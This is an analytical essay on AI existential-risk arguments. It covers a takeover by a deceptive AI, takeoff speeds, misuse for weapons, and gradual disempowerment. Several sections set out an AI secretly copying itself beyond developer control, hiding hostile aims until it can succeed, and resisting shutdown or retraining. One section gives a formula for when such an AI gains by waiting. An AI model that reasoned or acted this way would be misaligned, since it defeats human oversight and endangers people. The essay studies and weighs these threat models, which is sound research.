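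Another doubt is that an AI has only the computing power people give it until it has already taken over part of the world. A commenter on *That alien message the animation*, a post about a short story by Yudkowsky, makes this point and adds that this partial takeover is much of the difficulty. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* lists a related counterargument, that power takes many forms and being more competent may not outweigh all the other forms.

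Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI can get people to do physical work for it. In their illustrative takeover story, an AI called Sable secretly copies itself beyond its developer's control, gets money and human helpers through the internet, and eventually releases an engineered disease. They offer the story as one possible route and expect a real superintelligence to find a better one. The story doesn't require a robot army at the start, which weakens the objection considerably. But each helper or purchase could go wrong or attract attention, so the more an AI has to do through other people, the harder it is to avoid small failures before the takeover succeeds.

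### Aims that conflict with human control

Bostrom supported the second premise with two theses. One is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very capable AI need not share human goals. The other is that very different goals call for similar intermediate steps, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. In his well-known example, an AI with the single goal of making paperclips gets rid of people because they might turn it off and because their atoms are useful. Yudkowsky and Soares add that developers today adjust a network until its behaviour scores well, without choosing or understanding the goals that form inside it, so its goals may have little to do with what the developers intended.

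These theses show that a dangerous goal is possible and that power would serve most goals, but not that training will produce an AI that pursues any goal single-mindedly. An AI that cares about finishing the task in front of it, within limits it also cares about, gains little from taking over the world. AI Impacts also objects that the argument seems to apply to corporations, so anyone who accepts it should explain why corporations haven't already taken over.

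Defenders reply that a corporation is made of people and cannot outthink everyone else, whereas a small error in the goals of a powerful enough AI would be enough to cause catastrophe. The dispute then depends on how well developers can instil and check goals. Yudkowsky has long been pessimistic about this. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes a 2022 essay, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, in which he called it obvious that humanity would not solve the problem. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the 2025 book offers far too little evidence for so strong a conclusion. Their complaint is especially fair for the premise that developers will fail to instil the right goals, because it is a prediction about what a particular kind of training produces, and experiments can provide evidence on that.

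### Waiting until success is likely

Bostrom calls the third premise the treacherous turn. While an AI with bad aims is weak, it does best by cooperating, since people would shut it down or retrain it if it rebelled. Once it is strong enough, it no longer gains anything by cooperating. It would therefore behave like an AI with good aims until it struck.

How long an AI should wait depends on what it risks by waiting. Suppose it would succeed with probability p if it acted now and q if it acted later, and that there is a chance r that people replace, retrain or catch it in the meantime. If success is all it cares about, it should wait when

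(1 − r) × q > p

Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of success if it acts now and a 90% chance if it can still act in a year. With a 30% risk of losing its opportunity during that year, waiting gives it a 63% chance overall, so it should wait. If the risk is 80%, waiting gives it only an 18% chance. It should then act at once, and people would see it fail four times out of five.

The premise therefore holds best for an AI that expects to last. Today's leading models do not stay in the lead for long. Claude Fable 5.1 was near the top of Epoch's index in October 2026 and had a stronger successor by 9 November. Anthropic has said it will not retire Fable 5.2 before November 2027, but a model that is still available can be too far behind newer ones to attempt anything. An AI in that position has two ways to lower r: secretly copy itself somewhere safe, or leave the attempt to its successors and count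 on them to share its aims. Copying itself is risky because people might notice. Relying on successors is plausible if developers train successive models in similar ways, but an AI would need good grounds for doing so.

AIs also misjudge things, as people do, and some failures may harm them so little that they have no reason to avoid them. Either would produce warnings. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over what *Patching AI-found flaws becomes the new bottleneck* (Linford, 2026) describes as 80 loss-of-control incidents. *AI to ROI News & Analysis* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) connects the suit with the hacking of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. If the state's account is right, many small failures have already occurred before any catastrophe.

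That counts against the idea that present models are biding their time. It is weaker evidence about later models, because the systems that fail visibly are those that plan badly or do not care about being caught. When developers train a model until such incidents stop, they may have corrected its aims or only taught it to be more careful, and it is harder to know which if the model can tell when it is being tested. Warnings also help only if people act on them. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* argues that gradual progress is generally safer because people can experiment with weaker systems first, but adds that researchers may take each small step without evaluating it carefully. A clear threshold, such as switching on a particle collider or testing the first atomic bomb, gives them an obvious moment to stop and check.

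The third premise makes the argument hard to test. If a patient hostile AI would behave well, then good behaviour is no evidence against hostility. Barnett and his co-authors called their essay "Unfalsifiable stories of doom". But some behaviour would count against the premise. If the most capable systems keep making bids for control that they could have known would fail, they are not waiting, and the catastrophe, if it comes, will not be the first sign of trouble. Researchers can also look for hidden aims inside a model without relying on how it behaves.

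### A success that people cannot reverse

Bostrom argues that an AI that took over could prevent any rival, including a human one, from arising. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people have made most technologies safe by trying them, watching them fail and trying again, but that this method stops working at the first failure that kills everyone who could learn from it. Every test before that point involves an AI too weak to take over, so people get only one test under real conditions.

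Colonial history is a partial counterexample. AI Impacts notes that powerful countries have controlled weaker ones without wiping them out, and that most colonised countries eventually became independent. This is weaker evidence that humanity could recover than it seems, because colonial rulers depended on local labour, grew tired of the cost and faced opposition at home. An AI that could run its own power stations and chip factories would have none of those weaknesses.

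Until it could do that, however, an AI that killed everyone would soon lose its electricity. It would need people for a while, and a takeover in that period might be partial and reversible. Even Sable, in the story, prepares in secret for a long time before the disease, and afterward people hand more and more work to the machines. At some point people lose any chance of recovering, probably without noticing. So the standard illustration of a decisive catastrophe includes a fairly drawn-out process, and only the loss of the last chance to recover has to be abrupt.

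### How fast capability rises, and how suddenly catastrophe arrives

Many skeptics of the takeover argument doubt that AI will leap from weak to overwhelming. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the economist Robin Hanson argued the gradualist side first, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano took it over with his 2018 post "Takeoff speeds". Christiano argues that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, so before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world, someone will build a slightly worse one with almost as large an effect. He therefore expects the world to be changing fast already when the stronger AI arrives. He thought history mostly fit this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

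Christiano took the comparison with apes more seriously than any other opposing argument. Chimpanzees and humans have similar brains, yet only humans built a civilisation, which suggests that a small improvement can make an enormous difference. He replied that evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas developers select AI for usefulness at every stage, so they would not leave such a gain unused.

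Christiano also gave a test, by which takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Most people would still call some of these slow takeoffs fast. In an example from a discussion of *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, AI does the same work as people and its output triples every year. Suppose AI output now equals human output. Four years ago it was 1/81 of that, or about 1%. Total output has therefore grown from about 1.01 to 2, and any growth in what people produce completes the doubling. Next year AI output reaches 3 and the total reaches 4, which is the first one-year doubling. This is a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, although AI output has gone from about 1% of human output to three times human output in five years.

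In an exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky disputed the framing, objecting that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects to be further in the future (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Economic output may also be the wrong thing to watch, since an AI could end human control before it had a large effect on the economy.

But takeoff speed does not determine how suddenly a catastrophe would arrive. Capability can rise smoothly and still produce an abrupt takeover. If a takeover requires ten steps that must all work, an AI that manages each step 70% of the time has about a 3% chance of succeeding. At 90% a step the chance is 35%, and at 97% it is 74%. Gradual improvement can therefore make an almost hopeless attempt likely to succeed, and an AI that was waiting for good odds would then go from doing nothing to attempting a takeover. AI could also improve enormously within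 months, and people could then lose their influence over decades as they handed one decision after another to systems that never rebelled.

Christiano's argument therefore applies mainly to the first premise. If he is right, rivals will be more closely matched, and people will have strong but still controllable systems to study and to use for defence. He has not answered the third premise, and an AI that improves gradually has just as much reason to wait.

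Recent evidence points to fast progress in AI capability. In the 11 November 2026 issue of its newsletter, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, compared with a previous high of 169 for GPT-6 Astra, and judged the new score to be above trend. In September it had put the trend at about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point gain would normally take a little over four months. The scale shifts somewhat. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Fable 5.1 a score of 164, while Mantell and Stewart's October figures imply 166 for the same model. High benchmark scores also don't guarantee good performance on the job. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch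 expects of an employee.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its dates much further in November. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates were only slightly earlier than before. Then METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of that happening by November at under 4%.

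All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They mean an AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers if it could have only one or the other. Their separate methods give dates for its arrival from February 2027 to mid-2028. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

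This argument relies heavily on METR's estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. Anthropic's statements also support it, however. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #193*, quotes a warning in the company's filing to go public that it "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. If these estimates are roughly right, AI is speeding up research before it can do that research unaided, as Christiano's argument predicts. Progress can be continuous and still leave people very little time. At double the old pace, a six-month lead amounts to what used to be a year's worth of progress, so even small leads matter more.

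### A decisive event without a takeover

People could cause a decisive catastrophe by using AI to make a weapon, even if the AI had no aims of its own. AI Impacts calls this the catastrophic tools argument. The argument is that some technologies other than AI would endanger humanity if anyone developed them, and that AI poses an existential risk because it will speed up their development and put them within reach of more people. An engineered pandemic is the usual example. AI Impacts also gives two counterarguments: developing a terrible technology does not make its use likely, and weapons capable of causing extinction may not be feasible soon even with advanced AI.

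The second and third premises of the takeover argument don't apply to human attackers, and neither does the reason to expect no earlier failures. Human attackers are impatient and often incompetent. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 but hurt no one, because it had used a harmless strain. It then turned to nerve gas, which killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. If AI made such attacks easier, there would probably be several that failed or killed relatively few people, though a first attempt could succeed.

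The best experimental evidence on whether AI helps beginners do laboratory biology comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports an eight-week trial from the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (77 people). The chatbots ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Participants worked alone, without protocols or a teacher, on five tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

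The trial mainly measured whether people completed the three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with chatbots did (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%). The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. With so few successes, they could easily have missed a real benefit, and had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. So they pooled all five tasks after the fact and estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with chatbots also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and those who grew cells successfully did so about six days sooner. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any one chatbot, perhaps because much of the work is easier to copy from a video than from a description.

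The result is reassuring about mid-2025 models used by beginners. It also bears on takeover, since an AI that needs people to do its physical work faces the same difficulty. The result is much weaker evidence about anything else. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case, which would involve better models, more skilled users and purpose-built tools. On the other hand, they simplified the work and provided the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to arrange.

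The risk also depends on how many people try, not only on how skilled each one is. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to start a pandemic, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 1% a year. If each becomes 1.4 times as likely to succeed, it rises to 1.4%. If ten times as many people also try, because the task no longer looks hopeless, it rises to about 13%. The trial measured the effect on individual success but could not have measured the effect on how many people try.

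Developers' assessments of later models are less reassuring. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as reaching the lower of two risk thresholds, which covers help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In November it judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement in his review "Fable and Mythos 5.2", but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

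Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two forms. According to TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while Mythos is only for approved security and life-science organisations. This arrangement protects against misuse until someone offers an equally capable model without safeguards. In cybersecurity, models that anyone can download lag behind the leading models by six or seven months. If the gap in biology is similar, the safeguards on a leading model protect against misuse for about half a year.

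## The case that AI catastrophe would build up gradually

Several writers argue that AI could cause an existential catastrophe through harms or changes that each look manageable, without any human or machine doing something drastic, such as attempting a takeover or engineering a pandemic. The idea predates today's AI. In 2002 Nick Bostrom's list of existential risks included slow "whimpers", in which social evolution wears away what people value.

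The argument now has two main versions, which people often confuse. In Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, many small disruptions weaken society until something causes it to collapse. In gradual disempowerment, AI replaces people in one role after another, and this can end in catastrophe without a collapse.

### Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis

Kasirzadeh proposes that existential risk from AI can come from a series of smaller disruptions that gradually weaken "systemic resilience until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". These disruptions are the social harms of AI, such as disinformation, surveillance, cyberattacks and lost jobs. Writers on AI risk usually treat these harms separately from extinction. In 2023, for example, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said his worries were different from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, whose concerns he did not consider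 "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh rejects this separation because she thinks social harms could themselves lead to the catastrophe.

She bases this on systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another, and follows a disturbance through four stages. The disturbance begins, perhaps as a bug in one AI model, and spreads to whatever depends on that model. It then grows, because other systems build on the faulty output or because its effects feed back to where it began. Finally, it may push the whole system past a tipping point.

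Kasirzadeh looks for such loops in the economy, politics and the military. In one, a government expands surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions.

The same analysis distinguishes her hypothesis from the decisive one. In a takeover, the trouble comes from a single unchecked superintelligence that reaches almost every part of society. In her hypothesis, many different AI systems each cause trouble in some parts of society, and society gets worse at correcting itself as the trouble accumulates. Her diagram of this process zigzags to allow for partial recoveries.

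### The perfect storm of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040, when AI assistants and connected devices run much of daily life. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, and people can no longer be sure that a message from a friend is real. Criminals use hijacked household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to design pathogens. Both democratic and authoritarian governments watch their citizens, who censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs.

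Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets that AI trading had already made unstable, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too distrustful to cooperate in restoring order. Previously tolerable faults in AI systems now disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into wars, and civilisation may never recover.

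The scenario shows fairly well how separate harms could make one another worse. It gives much less support to Kasirzadeh's claim that a "modest perturbation" could bring down a sufficiently fragile society, because the scenario's trigger, a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents, is not modest. Such an attack would count as a wild card and might bring down a healthy society too. A better illustration would start with something that societies have often survived, such as a regional blackout or the failure of a large bank, and explain why it would cause collapse in 2040.

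### Four premises and a small model

The hypothesis needs four premises:

1. AI harms persist, so society has not recovered from one when the next arrives.
2. They interact, so harm in one area causes or worsens harm in others.
3. Together they lower society's coping capacity.
4. A moderate trigger then causes a collapse that people cannot reverse.

The first and third premises describe depletion, and the second adds cascades between sectors. A model with invented numbers shows how much the second matters. Suppose AI does 2 units of new damage a year to the economy and 2 to politics, and each sector repairs 20% of its accumulated damage a year. Damage in each then settles at 10, where repairs match new damage. Now suppose the accumulated damage in each sector also causes further damage in the other, equal to 10% of that accumulated damage each year. Damage in each then settles at 20. At 15%,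 it settles at 40, and at 20% or more it grows without limit. AI does the same amount of new damage in every case, so counting only new AI incidents would not distinguish a society that was coping from one that was heading for collapse.

The third premise needs qualifying because, as *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) points out, resilience is always resilience to a particular threat. A country could become worse at handling disinformation while getting better at handling epidemics. The reserve that unrelated harms jointly deplete would therefore have to be something people need in almost any emergency, such as public trust or government money. Kasirzadeh's scenario relies heavily on trust, and this is probably its most plausible part.

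*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) applies the same idea on a smaller scale, to risks that develop as people use AI repeatedly. It argues that these risks get less attention than a catastrophic event because they are harder to picture and to trace to a cause, not because they are less important. A risk can be important despite being hard to see, but that difficulty is not evidence of its importance.

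### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well because they cannot run without people. Voting, strikes and boycotts give people some deliberate control, but the paper suggests that these systems' dependence on people may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

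In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. Firms make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because firms need their work. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, firms that keep human staff will lose business to firms that don't. People will also have less reason to train for jobs they expect AI to take, which will make replacing them even more attractive.

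Culture has depended on people in a similar way. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss things could keep such an ideology going without human followers. AI already helps sustain at least one cultural pattern, though a minor one. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a volatile persona called Sydney. Users posted its outbursts online, the posts ended up in training data, and unrelated models now adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting.

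Rulers have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. Governments funded mainly by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A state that taxed AI companies and used AI for its administration and policing would hardly need its citizens, and it might be able to stop protests before they began.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on one of these systems to correct another shifts the burden from one to the other. If the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, for example, it would relieve poverty but make citizens dependent on a government that no longer depended on them. Companies can meanwhile spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades, so people who lose influence over the economy also lose influence over politics and culture. *Gradual disempowerment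 shell games and flinches* compares the usual replies to this argument to a shell game, because each is reasonable by itself but relies on a system that is also becoming less dependent on people.

Nothing has to fail in this account, and most steps may look like successes. Suppose people direct 99% of an economy's spending and AI systems direct 1%. The human part grows by 2% a year and the AI part by 30%. After ten years people are 22% richer and still direct about 90% of spending. After twenty they are 49% richer, without having had a bad year, but direct only 44%. Crime and corruption might fall over the same period, and public services might improve.

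Kulveit and his co-authors call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people cannot afford necessities. Paul Christiano described a similar slow loss of control in 2019.

This theory differs from Kasirzadeh's. She expects the capacity to cope with shocks to fall, whereas here the economy and the state could become steadily better at absorbing them while people lose the power to make either serve human interests. The process also needs no triggering event. Someone watching for accidents or signs of fragility could therefore miss all of it.

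### Would people push back?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both theories treat people as bystanders. He says the feedback loops in them only make matters worse, although people have often organised against technologies that threatened them. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–12, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike over AI, among other things, in 2023. He expects societies to divide into groups that depend on AI and groups that oppose it, and Europe, China and the United States to diverge.

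Jedlička thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could provoke a reaction strong enough to redirect its development, and calls this a "social singularity". Predicting disempowerment could therefore help prevent it.

In terms of the model above, he is saying that people repair damage faster as it grows. If the repair rate rose from 20% to 30% once damage passed 30, damage would hover around 30 even if the economy and politics each passed on 20%. Kulveit and his co-authors expect the repair rate to fall, because strikes and votes lose their force as AI replaces workers and soldiers. If it fell to 10%, damage would grow without limit even if the economy and politics each passed on only 10%.

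Past resistance gives Jedlička only limited support. He acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, responding to a different proposal, know of no good historical example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation. Their closest example is New Jersey, which still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. They add that unrest in one country does little to change policy in another. Kulveit and his co-authors say that countries that hold back might preserve their people's influence but fall behind economically, which would leave the most powerful economies where people have the least say.

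Jedlička is also a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose surveillance loop includes citizens whose resistance makes the government more repressive. Jedlička accepts that conflict over AI could turn violent and that nobody can predict how it would end. Violent conflict is the sort of disruption Kasirzadeh's hypothesis requires, so his argument makes a smooth decline less likely without making a collapse less likely. It is a stronger objection to gradual disempowerment, which depends on people failing to stop a process that takes years.

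Another objection, from *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, is that the convincing versions of the theory depend on one of two more familiar problems. If AI systems do what their owners want, the owners still have influence. So either the systems are not doing what people want, or a few people have gained power at everyone else's expense.

Defenders of the gradual disempowerment argument answer that competition could produce a result no owner wanted even if every AI followed its instructions, because an owner who put human interests first would lose to one who didn't. Kulveit and his co-authors also cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital is not enough to keep power when technology changes quickly. His example is the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to industrialists despite starting from a strong position. But many of those landowners stayed rich, so the example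 fits relative disempowerment much better than absolute disempowerment.

Competition of this kind is a problem even when every AI is obedient. But people with obedient and very capable AI advisers could ask them whether they were losing control, and could use them to negotiate limits with rivals, which is help that nobody in earlier arms races had. If AI reliably does what its owners want and ownership is widespread, gradual disempowerment seems considerably less likely than those who warn of it suggest.

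### Survival stories and slow risks

Cappelen and his co-authors approach AI risk from the other end, by asking how humanity might survive. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, analyse an argument with two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that it will then destroy humanity. They find four main ways for the argument to fail:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles keep AI from becoming powerful enough.
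- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any AI that wants to.

Humanity survives if any one of these four layers works. The chance of destruction is the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first did, and so on. If each layer had a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones had failed, the risk would be about 6%. For the risk to fall below 1%, four equally reliable layers would each need a more than 68% chance of working after the earlier ones had failed. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think that anyone who dismisses the risk must be unreasonably confident in at least some of these layers. They deliberately leave open how AI would destroy humanity, but mention gradual economic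 disempowerment as one possibility.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh replies in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) that the model works for decisive risks but leaves out accumulative ones. A technical plateau would rule out a superintelligence, but not harm from weaker systems already installed throughout the economy, government and armed forces.

She compares accumulative risk to financial crises. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from others, so small failures did no lasting harm and gave regulators no reason to act until the whole system was fragile. If accumulative risk resembles the banking case, society may absorb early AI accidents so well that nobody sees a need to ban further development, which is the response Cappelen and his co-authors hope an accident might prompt.

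In December 2025 Cappelen and colleagues answered that their model covers slow risks because it looks thousands of years ahead. If fairly weak AI led to extinction over several centuries, they would not count that as a technical plateau, because the AI would have turned out to be powerful enough to cause extinction. This keeps the model consistent but makes it less useful, because if AI progress stopped tomorrow, nobody could tell whether humanity had reached the safe kind of plateau. Their stronger point is that a gradual build-up of AI power could still end in sudden extinction.

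They also disagree with Vredenburgh about the precautionary principle, under which, roughly, decision-makers should avoid policies with a significant chance of very serious harm. Suppose each of 1,000 uses of AI adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. An official who considers a single use will approve it, because the risk is tiny and the benefit is real, but all 1,000 together carry a risk of nearly 10%. Vredenburgh points out that the principle does not specify which decision to assess.

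Cappelen and his co-authors reply that each year of development also makes development harder to stop later, and that an official should count this as part of the risk. The total will eventually cross whatever limit the principle sets. But they accept that it may be hard to tell in practice when that has happened, so Vredenburgh's difficulty remains for real officials, who have to decide about one system at a time.

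### Is the loss permanent?

Kasirzadeh considers the objection to her fourth premise that societies have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected than any earlier civilisation, and cites how COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection explains why a collapse might spread worldwide, but not why people could never rebuild. After COVID-19, most economies were growing again within a year or so of the first lockdowns. She needs a separate argument about recovery, which the 2040 scenario does not provide.

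Kulveit and his co-authors have a better argument for permanence. People have been able to end or outlast terrible regimes partly because those regimes needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI did all of that, a society could treat people badly indefinitely without collapsing. But here, as in a takeover, people keep some power as long as AI depends on human workers, so the point of no return would probably come late, perhaps after decades in which people could still have changed course. Cappelen and his co-authors note, though, that AI becomes harder to remove the more widely people use it, which could bring that point forward.

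Whether relative disempowerment is an existential catastrophe depends partly on values, so better forecasts would not settle the disagreement. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne count a loss of autonomy, in which people can no longer make meaningful choices about their lives, but not a loss of control, in which AI holds political power but leaves people largely free in private. On that definition, a rich and comfortable humanity with no say in its future has survived. Kulveit and his co-authors call the same outcome an enormous loss of human potential.

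### Measuring slow erosion

Kasirzadeh expects critics to say that accumulative risk is too complex to track. She replies that the complexity is realistic and calls for monitoring systems and simulations, but sets no threshold at which society would be in danger. Kulveit and his co-authors suggest measuring AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation, among other things. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), no formal framework yet clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even for military systems alone, and people might not notice the loss of control until they had already given up authority.

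Labour's long-run share of GDP is relevant to the first step of the economic argument. When Kulveit and his co-authors wrote, it showed no sign that the economy had stopped depending on people, but it may be a poor early warning. In a model they adapt from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks and collapse only shortly before AI can do them all. Rising wages are therefore consistent with either safety or approaching disempowerment.

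The largest direct measurement is of how individuals rely on AI. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, and two had worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The team assessed whether a conversation could leave someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that were not really their own, or acting against their own values. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated each of these three risks in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

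Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common of the three severe ratings, at 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these daily. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of harm, compared with under 1% in software development. In some relationship conversations, users asked for romantic messages word for word and apparently sent them unchanged. In 0.048% of all conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that people had actually adopted false beliefs or acted on them. They probably missed other cases, since someone who regrets following advice may never go back and say so.

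The rates for severe cases are rough estimates. On a test set, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and a conversation that a human rated "moderate" and the model rated "severe" would count as agreement. Severe cases are also so rare that if the model wrongly rated even 1 harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would make up about two thirds of the reported rate.

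These results show that some of the harms in Kasirzadeh's first premise occur. They cannot show that the harms persist, because the researchers looked at single conversations rather than following people over time. Among conversations that users sent feedback on, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kind of person who sends feedback may also have changed. The study provides almost no evidence on whether AI is displacing people from the economy or government.

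Its most useful finding for the wider argument is that users gave a thumbs-up to the worrying conversations more often than to conversations in general, so their feedback may not correct the problem. Jedlička expects people to resist when they feel a technology threatens their freedom, but many of these users apparently felt no such threat. Training models on such ratings may also reinforce the behaviour. The ratings record only how people felt at the time, however, and some users later wrote that they wished they had trusted their own intuition.

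Evidence on attachment and trust is thinner. Jedlička describes a 2026 study by Nozawa and colleagues in which children bonded within days with robots that could not speak, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. The study is relevant to the claim that AI can take over human roles in culture and family life, though a few days reveal little about what happens over a childhood. Kasirzadeh cites a 2024 study by Murray and colleagues that documented self-censorship under surveillance in Uganda and Zimbabwe. It supports the claim that surveillance silences people, but because it was qualitative, it doesn't measure how fast trust is declining.

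A more exact definition is available for one person who takes advice from an AI. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) measures disempowerment as

disempowerment = what the person could achieve alone − what they can expect to achieve with the AI

and judges both by the goals the person had at the start. If someone could reach 60 alone but can expect only 50 after coming to rely on the AI, the index is 10. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* leaves changes in the person's goals for future work, although those are a large part of what worries Kulveit and his co-authors about culture. Extending the index to a whole society would be harder still, because there is no second society without AI to compare it with.

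Some findings would still count against each theory. Kasirzadeh's theory predicts that countries which use AI heavily will take longer and longer to recover from shocks of similar size. If they recover at least as quickly as before, her third premise would be weaker. Regulators could also test reserves directly, as central banks have done since the 2008 crisis by calculating whether banks could survive a hypothetical shock. The theory of gradual disempowerment predicts that governments will become less responsive to citizens as AI provides more government revenue, which researchers could check by comparing countries.

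Few proponents have dated their predictions, but Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, did so in 2024. He gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction, and put most of that probability between 2030 and 2040.

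## Telling a single event from a cascade in hard cases

The two accounts of AI catastrophe are easier to tell apart by definition than in particular scenarios. The takeover that Yudkowsky and Soares describe starts with a long period of secret preparation. Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040 builds up over years but ends in a cyberattack that a historian could date to the minute. Even her example of a decisive catastrophe, an AI that makes paperclips, proceeds in steps: the AI acquires computing power, uses it to gain control of infrastructure, and gets better at acquiring more each time.

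Writers can therefore classify the same collapse in opposite ways. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls a failure of connected systems "decisive" if a clear trigger pushes them past a threshold and they collapse faster than people can respond. It adds that the vulnerability builds up beforehand. Kasirzadeh calls a very similar process accumulative.

### Five questions in one

Asking whether a disaster was sudden or gradual combines at least five questions: how many causes it had, how fast it came, how much warning people got, whether anyone directed it, and how long people had to reverse it. The answers can vary independently. The blackout of July 1996 had several causes and took half a minute. Leaded petrol was a single cause that did harm for decades, although public-health experts had warned against it in the 1920s. A hurricane is fast and nobody directs it, but it usually comes with days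 of warning. Even if each question had only two possible answers, there would be 32 combinations, and "sudden" and "gradual" name at most two of them.

The number of AI systems involved does not determine how quickly a catastrophe unfolds, though Kasirzadeh pairs a single AI with rapid collapse and many AI systems with slow decline. One widely used AI could do slow damage for decades, and many trading programs together can crash a market within minutes, as they did in May 2010.

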